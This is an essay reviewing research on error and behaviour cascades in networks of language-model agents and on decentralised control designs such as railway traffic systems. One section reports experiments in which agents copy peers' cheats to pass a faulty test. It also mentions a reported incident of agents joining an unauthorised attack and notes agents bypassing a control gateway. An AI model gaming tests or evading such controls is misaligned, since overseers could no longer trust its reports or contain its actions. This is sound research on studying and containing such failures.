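The factor for independent teams is hard to interpret. Their agents exchange no messages, so one agent cannot pass an error to another, and the paper's classification of errors lists no coordination failures for these teams. The agents can still make the same mistake separately, with nobody to catch it, but that is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade.

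The paper also uses one trace-level figure per architecture for all six benchmarks, so it cannot show whether amplification depends on the task. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures, such as the number of extra turns a team needed, the trace-level figure did not significantly predict success. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence that a coordinator prevents wrong answers.

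### Which tasks suit which team

The type of task made a much bigger difference:

| Task | Single agent | Debating agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Debate was the best arrangement for web browsing, where it solved 9.2% more tasks than a single agent, and for office tasks, where it solved 5.6% more. In financial analysis it did almost as well as a central coordinator. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning.

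Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a task splits into parts. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news while another searches company filings. But making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

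Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, especially in software repair, where each configuration had only 20 tasks. The best-supported result is that teams help less when a single agent's success rate is already above about 45%.

The results only partly carried over to newer models. In a web-browsing test of GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3.0 models, either debate or a central coordinator still worked best. But with both Gemini models, independent teams, which work without checks, now beat a single agent.

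### Predicting where an error will spread

Several recent models are designed to predict, before a team starts work, whether an error will spread. In the *From Spark to Fire* (2026) model, errors grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from one neighbour, δ is the rate at which it corrects its own errors, and ρ depends on how the agents are connected. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ is that number. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, errors would grow at first if each agent read more than three others.

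*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) uses a branching process to model faults that pass between coding agents, with the standard mean cascade size of 1/(1-λ). The model assumes a fixed chance of passing on a fault, although real agents respond to test results and earlier messages. Links between agents can also help them correct one another, so *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network can be reliable and still keep errors from spreading. According to that paper, debate between agents does not consistently beat a simple vote.

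Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent's response to errors instead of assuming a single rate. They run the same task with and without an inserted error and have another language model score how much each agent's input and output change. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error, much like the gain of each car in a convoy. They then multiply the estimates along each path through the team and add the results. If every agent passed on 60% of an error, for example, about 22% would remain after a chain of three agents.

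The method was tested on six arrangements of agents, including debate, voting and a hierarchy. Its predictions of which conditions would be most sensitive to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A regression that predicted the final effect directly reached 0.47.

The method can also identify an agent whose work has deteriorated more than the errors it received would explain. Giving that agent relevant documents raised the team's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased token use by 16%. The comparison teams got no documents, so part of the gain may come from having documents at all rather than from giving them to the right agent.

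## Language-model agents that copy one another

Agents can influence one another just by seeing one another's choices, even if they aren't working on the same task. Granovetter's riot model describes this for a crowd in which everyone sees everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied units that see only their neighbours in a network.

In Watts's model, a unit changes once a set share φ of its neighbours has changed, and it never changes back. If φ is 0.18, one changed neighbour is enough to change a unit with five neighbours (20%), but a unit with six needs two, because one is only 17%. Watts calls a unit with k neighbours "vulnerable" if a single changed neighbour is enough to change it, which requires φ to be no more than 1/k.

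### When one change can reach a whole network

One change can start a very large cascade only if vulnerable units form a connected group that stretches across the network. To find out when they do, follow a link from a unit that has just changed. The chance that the unit at the other end has k links is k × p_k / z, where p_k is the share of units with k links and z is the average number of links. If that unit is vulnerable, it changes too and exposes its other k-1 neighbours. The branching ratio is therefore

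λ = Σ k(k-1) ρ_k p_k / z

where ρ_k is the chance that a unit with k links is vulnerable. Watts's condition for a global cascade amounts to λ being above 1. For a large random network with a threshold of 0.18, the formula gives:

| Average links per unit | Vulnerable units | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 |

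Global cascades are possible only between about 1 and 5.8 links per unit. Below this range, the network is split into small, separate pieces. Above it, most units have too many neighbours for a single neighbour to affect them.

At the lower edge of the range, cascade sizes in Watts's simulations followed a power law with α = 3/2, as in a critical branching process. At the upper edge, 6.14 links in his networks of 1,000 units, the distribution had two peaks. Out of 1,000 trials, one cascade spread through the entire network and the others stayed small.

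Cascades are rare near the upper edge because most changes reach only units that don't change when just one neighbour has. But if a change reaches the vulnerable group, the whole group changes, and many other units then have two or three changed neighbours, which is enough to change them too. Almost every unit is also within reach, because in a large random network with six links per unit, more than 99% of units belong to one connected piece, compared with about 9% at 1.05 links. An operator of such a network might see only tiny cascades for years and reasonably conclude that it was stable.

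These results apply to cascades that start from one or very few units. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough units change at the start.

### Following the majority

Watts assumed a threshold rule, but researchers can measure how language models respond to their peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, recorded how often an agent adopted a claim as more of its peers endorsed it. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, similar to a threshold with a gradual transition. The threshold depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

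De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a similar curve for choices between two opinions. They usually ran groups of 50 copies of one model. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which to support, with no memory of earlier steps. Its chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

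where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent has a 69% chance of picking the opinion it prefers. When 90% of the group holds the other opinion, that chance falls to 8%. This is less than the 10% who already hold the preferred opinion, so the majority grows even though every agent leans the other way. If h is 0.3, the chance is 12% and the majority slowly shrinks. For β = 2, a majority can last against the agents' preference only if h is below about 0.27, and for β of 1 or less, no such majority can last.

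De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about topics from gun control to cats and dogs. By this calculation, a majority could keep a group on the opinion it would otherwise reject, in more than 60% of pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a ChatGPT model.

They also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. On one topic, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50 to a new opinion, which the group kept after they were removed. On another, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

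De Marzo and colleagues call the tipped groups "misaligned" only in the sense that each supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. When the choice is pizza or pasta, neither answer is wrong. The agents also had little basis for choosing besides the majority, because they saw no arguments and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to a minimum in the models that allowed this. Changing the wording of the prompt could also move an opinion pair across the boundary.

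In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preference weakened. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can also create biases that individual agents do not have, and that the effect of group size is nonlinear.

### Parallel worlds of song recommendations

In De Marzo's experiments, each agent could change its opinion many times. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied agents that each acted once, in sequence. They adapted the Music Lab experiment of 2006, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". Each person could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

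Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs, 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent had a short profile with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every model had 17 worlds:

| Type of world | Number of worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
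| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of earlier recommendations |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same counts, with the most recommended songs listed first |

Every world started from zero, so any early lead came from the agents themselves. The independent world shows which songs a model favours without information about other agents' choices.

The first main measure is divergence, the distance between the recommendations in an influence world and those in the independent world. If p is a song's share of recommendations under influence and q is its independent share, divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all songs. It is zero if the shares match. It would be 0.37 for two songs that split the recommendations evenly in the independent world but 90 to 10 under influence. Under strong influence, divergence averaged 1.19 across the 13 models.

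The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same rules. It was about 0.3 percentage points when agents judged independently and 2.4 points under strong influence. For comparison, the average song's share is 2.1%, and the difference would be 4.2 points if two worlds recommended entirely different songs. Under strong influence, a song's success therefore depended heavily on which world it was in.

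Divergence in the model worlds was about nine times as high as in the human data under weak influence and four times as high under strong influence. Models that reason before they answer did better than the others. The next table compares two predictors of a song's final success: its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents or people in the same world. A value of 1 means perfect prediction.

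| Population | Independent share, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Copies of one model may prefer the same songs, so a strong match between the first 30 agents' choices and a song's success does not by itself prove copying. But in the models without reasoning, those choices predicted success much better than the choices of 1,440 independent agents did. If shared preferences were the whole explanation, the larger group should have been the better predictor.

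Human cascades tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. The later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Some model worlds moved closer to the ranking and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The model worlds might still have corrected themselves after more than 720 agents.

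Models that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of -0.85 under strong influence and -0.55 under weak influence. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people did under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks or pressure to conform could increase it.

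De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more. The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks, though neither study tested this. An agent shown only a list of opinions has nothing to judge except which opinion is in the majority, however capable it is, whereas an agent that understands lyrics well can rely on its own opinion of a song.

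The comparison with people is rough. People in the original experiment listened to different songs, chose how many to play, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. They also favoured songs near the top of a list much more than most models did, which may make people look more responsive to popularity than they were. Hashemi and colleagues say that a matched experiment with people is needed to rule out the effects of these design differences.

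### How cheating spreads

Agents can copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents to report a problem they could not solve as specified. Writing code that passed the faulty test counted as cheating.

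Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

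One accepted cheat had most of the effect, as this experiment with three OpenAI models shows:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Watts's terms, most of these agents were vulnerable, because a single example could tip them.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When it was labelled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate to 68%. Most agents also copied cheats that the automatic check had labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer did the labelling, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them cheated.

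Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. But a visible cheat also shows them a method that works, which may explain why they still copy cheats that were rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce the copying.

Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

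Warnings from honest agents helped too, especially early on. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat among six submissions led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record had almost no effect.

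### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

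The planted cheater did not start all of the cheating. In a network of this size, 11% is about 21 agents, but only the cheater's six neighbours could see its code. The others may have been influenced by seeing honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The cascade therefore probably had many starting points, and the result does not show that one cheater can spread cheating to almost a third of a network.

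Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. Each agent worked on only one problem, and all 3,055 agents given the second one followed the rule. The same arrangement of agents, with a planted cheater, can therefore produce a cascade on one task and none on another.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite for beliefs, which spread further in clustered networks. This could be because agents that must see several examples before copying something are more likely to see them in a cluster, while a behaviour that agents copy after one example spreads faster along random links. But Vaid's experiment had little statistical power to detect a difference between the two types of network.

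Similar copying may have occurred outside a planned study. In July 2026, up to 700 OpenAI test agents took part in an unauthorised attack on another company, according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026), and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. However, Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers the strength of this influence unclear.

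### Cascades and power laws among agents

The music and cheating experiments show that agents' choices can build on one another, and De Marzo's experiments show that groups can switch abruptly and stay switched. None of them measures a power law. Researchers would need to record the sizes of many separate cascades to do that, and eight worlds or 12 networks are far too few.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) fitted a power law to cascade sizes on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. It applied the methods of Clauset and colleagues to an archive of the site and estimated the exponent α at 2.57 ± 0.02 for cascades of size 104 or more. The power law fitted much better than an exponential and slightly better than a log-normal, but the test could not distinguish it from a truncated power law.

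With α = 2.57, cascade sizes have a finite mean but infinite variance, and ten times as many cascades would make the largest about four times as big. The exponent is well above the 3/2 of a critical branching process, so it is not evidence that the site is near a critical point. Cascade sizes alone also cannot show that agents copied one another, because many agents might have responded to the same post independently.

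A power law may also be the wrong curve for groups that follow a majority. Near the upper edge of Watts's range, and in groups that can settle on either of two opinions, the distribution of outcomes has two peaks. A power law fitted to the small cascades in such a group could badly underestimate the chance of one that reaches everybody.

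## General architectures for autonomous systems without a central controller

Most defences against cascades suit only one kind of network. Retry budgets, for example, apply only where programs send requests, and time gaps only where one vehicle follows another. But engineers have also developed general control architectures for large systems whose units have to act on their own. The oldest has been used to manage trains around Tokyo since the 1990s, and the newest, for populations of AI agents, are still mostly theoretical.

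### Autonomous decentralised systems

Hitachi builds computers that control steel mills, subways and high-speed trains. Ihara and Funabashi recall in *Systems Approach to Computing Dependability in and out of Hitachi* that faults became harder to isolate as these systems grew, and sometimes caused a "domino effect". In 1977, Kinji Mori and his colleagues at Hitachi began developing an alternative, the autonomous decentralised system.

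Engineers normally design a whole system and then divide it into parts. Mori and Shiibashi (2009), in *Trend of Autonomous Decentralized System Technologies and Their Application*, start from the parts and treat faults as normal, because some part of a large system is usually broken, under repair or not yet built. They require two properties:

- Autonomous controllability: if one subsystem fails, the others can still manage themselves and do their own jobs.
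- Autonomous coordinability: if one subsystem fails, the others can still coordinate with one another.

Both must also hold while engineers repair or add a subsystem. Each subsystem therefore has to be self-contained, use only local information and run without commands from the others. Despite the name, engineers would usually call this distributed control, because the subsystems exchange messages.

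Subsystems exchange messages through a data field, a network on which every subsystem broadcasts. The sender labels each message with a code for its content, such as a train's position, and doesn't address it to anyone. Each subsystem uses the codes to pick out the messages it needs and starts work once all its inputs have arrived. Engineers can therefore add a new receiver without changing the sender, as Ogawa, Nomizu and colleagues explain in *Next-generation Autonomous Decentralized Architecture and DX-ready Industrial Edge Computers*.

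Important programs run as several copies, which broadcast their results labelled with the same code. Each receiver compares the results and uses the one that most copies agree on, so the vote needs no central judge. A faulty copy can also detect its own error by comparing its result with the others. If each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But copies that share a software flaw produce the same wrong result, and the receivers accept it. Voting would have helped little in the AT&T outage of 1990, because every switch ran the same faulty program.

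The best-known example is ATOS, the traffic control system of the railway company JR East. When the company was founded in 1987, staff still set signals by hand and telephoned each other to manage traffic on about 92% of its Tokyo lines, according to *Full Upgrade of ATOS to Improve Safety and Reliability of Railway Services* (Yoshida, Akutsu and colleagues, 2014). ATOS entered service on one line in 1996 and covered 20 lines, or about 1,270 km, by 2014. JR East added lines one at a time without disturbing those already connected.

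ATOS has run for decades on some of the world's busiest railways, which is good evidence that the design works in practice. It is weaker evidence that the data field is what contains faults, because there is no equivalent railway network with a central system to compare it with. The accounts of ATOS also come from the companies that built and run it. Trains can usually stop safely when information is missing, an advantage that many other networks lack.

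### Autonomic computing

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes IBM's proposed solution, which was to build systems that manage themselves according to goals that people set. The term "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort.

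The basic unit is a piece of hardware or software, such as a database, together with a program that manages it. The manager repeats four steps, using a shared store of knowledge:

1. Monitor the managed unit and its surroundings.
2. Analyse the data for problems.
3. Plan a response.
4. Execute the plan.

In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program uses log files and a map of which modules depend on which to determine that only one of the three caused the errors, and it sends a report to a developer. Restoring service before diagnosing the fault gives the error less time to spread.

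Managers advertise services in a directory, negotiate agreements with one another and refuse requests that conflict with their own goals. A manager whose supplier performs badly may switch to another. This is sensible for one manager, but if thousands leave a slow supplier for the same alternative, they could overload that one too. Software that steered users to the remaining servers overloaded Microsoft's gateways in this way.

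Kephart and Chess expect systems to defend themselves against cascades that local repairs have not stopped, though this is more a goal than a mechanism. They also warn that it will be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, a later IBM paper by White, Hanson and colleagues, reports validating many of the ideas in two prototypes, which is far less evidence than decades of rail service.

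### Five ways to spread the loop

One loop may be unable to manage a very large system, or one with several owners. Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues (2012), in *On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe five ways to divide the work:

| Pattern | Who does what | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Each unit runs its own loop and shares only what it monitors | Fast local decisions | Units may keep undoing one another's changes |
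| Coordinated control | Each unit runs its own loop and coordinates every step with its peers | No single point of failure | Agreement can be slow and costly |
| Regional planning | Units monitor, analyse and execute, while one planner per region makes the plans | Regions with different owners can cooperate | Units cannot coordinate while carrying out a plan |
| Master/slave | Units monitor and execute, while a centre analyses and plans | Efficient plans for the whole system | The centre is a bottleneck and a single point of failure |
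| Hierarchical control | Complete loops run at several levels, with the lower ones acting faster | Urgent decisions stay local | Levels may make conflicting decisions |

A network of traffic cameras uses the first pattern. Each camera regularly checks that its neighbours respond. If one fails, the others remove it from their lists and reorganise the group that reports a traffic jam, without agreeing on a joint plan.

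The researchers based the patterns on their experience of building such systems and on discussions at a seminar. They support the benefits and risks with arguments rather than comparative results. However, the risk in the first row has occurred in practice, with the alternating health checks in the 2025 AWS outage.

### Organic computing

Christian Müller-Schloer, Hartmut Schmeck and others developed the observer/controller design as part of organic computing, a German research programme that began in the 2000s. In this design, units organise themselves and a supervisor steps in only when the result is bad. The supervisor's observer condenses data about the units into a few indicators, and its controller compares these with goals that people have set. If the goals are not being met, the controller can change the units' rules, the links between them or their surroundings. The units are meant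 to keep working if the supervisor fails.

Lifts in a tall building show why this can be useful. If each lift answers the nearest call, several may end up travelling together, so passengers wait a long time and then several lifts arrive at once. No lift is faulty, and none can detect the problem from its own data.

The observer can use entropy to measure how spread out the lifts are. Entropy equals -Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of lifts in each part of the building. For four lifts, it is 2 bits if they are all in different parts and 0 if they are all in the same part. If entropy drops, the controller can make one lift skip a call. But lifts may gather on the ground floor for a good reason, such as the morning rush, so the controller also needs a goal like short waiting times.

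The main tests have been simulations, including some of lifts and traffic lights. The short trading pause in the 2010 flash crash followed a similar principle, since the exchange's software intervened only when the price was about to move too far.

### One failure under each design

Suppose a railway line has 20 stations, and each station's computer broadcasts when the next train will leave. Other stations use these times to decide which trains to hold for connections. After a software update, station 7 reports departures ten minutes later than the real times. Stations 6 and 8 hold trains unnecessarily, which makes those trains late, and other stations then hold trains for them.

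In an autonomous decentralised system, the effect of a faulty update depends on how many copies of the program have it. If only one of three copies does, the receivers accept the majority output from the other two and nobody holds a train, but if all three do, the receivers accept the error. Engineers might still have caught the flaw earlier, because the design lets them run a new program on live data without sending its output to equipment.

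If station 7 stops broadcasting, the others need a substitute for its data. *Safety Technologies in Autonomous Decentralized Railway Control System and its Future Studies* (Ryoki, Kunifuji and Itoh, 2018) describes default values for this purpose. A receiver can use the last value it received, a preset value or a marker that the data is missing, depending on what is safest for its task. The last value keeps trains moving but soon goes out of date. A cautious default is necessary for railway signals but may not be for a passenger display.

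An autonomic manager at station 7 would compare the reported times with actual departures, find that the errors began with the update, and restore the old program. This would remove the cause even if all three copies have the flaw, but other stations may hold trains until the repair is complete. If the stations share only monitoring data, stations 6 and 8 may also independently send trains onto the same spare track, which a regional planner could prevent.

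An observer for the whole line does nothing until delays pass a limit. The controller then changes a rule, for example by letting every station hold trains for at most two minutes. This works without identifying the faulty station, so it also works for faults that nobody expected. However, some trains are already late by the time the rule changes, and the new rule also breaks connections that passengers needed.

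| Question | Autonomous decentralised system | Autonomic computing | Observer/controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each unit observe? | Broadcasts with the codes it needs | Its managed unit and its surroundings | Local data, while the observer watches the whole |
| What may it do alone? | Its own job, with default values if data is missing | Repair, retune or replace a supplier | Everything its current rules allow |
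| How does it settle conflicts? | Each receiver takes a majority vote | Negotiation, or a planner in some patterns | The controller changes rules or links |
| What stops a cascade? | Receivers reject or replace faulty data | The manager repairs the cause | The controller limits the spread |
| Where has it been tested? | Railways and factories | Prototypes | Mainly simulations |

The three designs could work together. The railway in the example could use voting, local repair and a supervisor for the whole line. It would need the supervisor mainly for shared flaws, which voting misses, and for failures that spread faster than local repair can fix them.

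### Proposals for populations of AI agents

Railway subsystems have fixed jobs and a known list of message types, whereas a language-model agent may respond to any text it reads. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network. It recommends realistic simulations of agent networks, monitoring for instability, and secure protocols for interactions. This is a research agenda rather than a finished architecture, and it leaves open, for example, which agents should monitor which and who could disconnect them.

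Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to act early and at scale, before they fully understand a risk, because acting later may no longer work. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic. A cascade can grow quickly during a delay. In a branching process with λ = 2, it has affected 15 units on average after three further stages, but 2,047 after ten. However, regulators who act early will also act on many disturbances that would have died out by themselves, since most do. Kolt and colleagues accept that human review may be too slow and that automated oversight may be necessary despite its own risks. They also want rules that adapt to new information, and risk thresholds that take cascades into account.

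The most detailed proposal is a framework for companies that run many agents. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, assign a different discipline to each of four layers:

| Layer | Discipline | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Control theory | Spending limits, checks that feed back into the agent's plan |
| Group of agents | Complex adaptive systems | Isolation cells, limits on shared memory, a mix of different models |
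| People supervising agents | Cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback | Summaries, serious alerts that go straight to executives |
| Whole fleet | Reliability engineering | Gradual releases, automatic return to older versions |

The second layer deals most directly with cascades. It is meant to keep the branching ratio below 1 under the heaviest expected load. Companies would estimate the ratio by replaying real traffic in a simulation of all the agents and their links. They would also divide agents into isolated cells, as cloud providers do with their services, so that a cascade cannot spread beyond its cell.

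But a ratio just below 1 would be a poor target because the average cascade would still be large. The ratio may also change with the task, as the spread of cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

CASE also treats a heavy tail in the sizes of error cascades as an early warning that a fleet is approaching a critical point. Estimating the branching ratio directly would probably give an earlier warning, because it requires data from far fewer cascades. A heavy tail can also have other causes.

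Another control adjusts how much the agents may do alone. If a company wants at least 99% of decisions to be acceptable, it can tolerate 1,000 bad ones out of 100,000. As agents use up this "error budget", they need human approval for more of their actions, and when their performance improves, they need it for fewer. This is negative feedback, but it responds to total errors, so a single fast cascade could use up the whole budget before anyone tightened the rules.

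Telukunta and colleagues also warn that making agents easier to launch can overwhelm the people supervising them. Doubling a fleet from 100 to 200 agents raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. They propose giving supervisors better tools as the fleet grows. Adding supervisors would also help, but hiring them in proportion to the number of pairs would soon be unaffordable.

Their studies measure gaps in current practice and do not test whether CASE stops cascades. They classified 62 public incidents involving AI agents and judged that interactions between agents played some part in 27%. None of the 22 commercial and open-source tools they reviewed fully covered the group layer, and they found no public evidence of any control at that layer in 35 company deployments. Language models initially classified the incidents, and models from two providers agreed only moderately (a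 kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). The deployment study counts a control as missing if the company has not described it publicly, so actual practice may be better.

### Identity, accountability and agent markets

Several of these controls depend on knowing which agent did what. In the CASE framework, each agent gets a cryptographic identity, a central registry lists agents and their links, and signed records connect each action to the instructions and data behind it. Data in shared memory is labeled with its source and an expiry date.

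Suppose one agent wrongly marks a harmless login as an attack and saves this in shared memory. Other agents read the entry and lock hundreds of staff out of their accounts. Source labels let an operator trace all the lockouts, which would otherwise look like hundreds of separate incidents, to the false entry and reverse them. But labels do not stop the first lockouts, and an agent with a valid identity can still make mistakes.

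Identity also matters when agents belong to different owners and trade services, as Kephart and Chess imagined. It lets buyers avoid agents with bad records and helps injured parties find out whom to hold responsible. Hammond and colleagues list shared infrastructure for agents and legal liability for harm among the tasks for governments. But records of who did what would probably not have prevented the flash crash, since the programs involved were mostly following legitimate instructions. An agent market would also need limits on the agents' combined behaviour, such as trading pauses.

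### How a centre comes back

Registries and supervisors reintroduce a central component, and so a common point of failure. Suppose a population of agents is divided into 20 isolated cells, each independently down 1% of the time. All 20 are practically never down together. If all their traffic goes through one gateway that is down 0.1% of the time, average downtime rises only from 1% to 1.1%, but all 20 cells now stop together for almost nine hours a year. CASE's reference design has this weakness because its agents reach tools and data through a central gateway.

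Even ATOS has needed some central functions. Yoshida and colleagues describe an upgrade that replaced the single route in its original data network with two fully independent ones. As more trains ran across several lines, a delay on one line increasingly affected others, and staff had to pass on the news by hand. The upgrade therefore added predictions for the whole region. Ryoki and colleagues describe a signal system in which a central unit still computes the signal commands, and suggest that the signals' own controllers could take over some of this work.

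Defenders of layered designs reply that a centre is acceptable if the lower layers can work without it. JR East's Suica ticket system, which handled almost 20 million transactions a day by 2009, is an example. A ticket gate has 0.2 seconds to read a card, calculate the fare and open. It calculates the fare using information that the entry gate wrote on the card. Gates and servers exchange records only hourly or daily, so a gate should not need the central server to let someone through. CASE applies a similar idea to supervision, with each team overseeing its own agents within limits that the company sets.

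This reply is more convincing for a centre that stops working than for one that sends wrong instructions. A supervisor that gives every cell the same faulty rule can cause more damage than a cascade, and do so faster. Units can reduce this risk by rejecting orders outside fixed limits, and operators can try each new rule in one cell first. Both precautions slow a correct response to a real emergency.

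A Suica gate that works without the central server is harmless, but an AI agent that can reach its tools without the gateway bypasses the gateway's control. When the gateway fails, the safer default for most agents is probably to stop, as a train does when its signal fails. An agent halfway through moving money or restarting a server would first need a safe way to finish or undo the task.

Operators can find out whether the lower layers work on their own only by switching off the upper ones. Telukunta and colleagues, who ran such platforms, report that manual overrides, circuit breakers and rollbacks to older versions stayed useful only when staff practised them regularly. In a first drill for a population of agents, operators could disconnect one cell from the registry and gateway for an hour and check that every agent in it finishes its task or stops safely.
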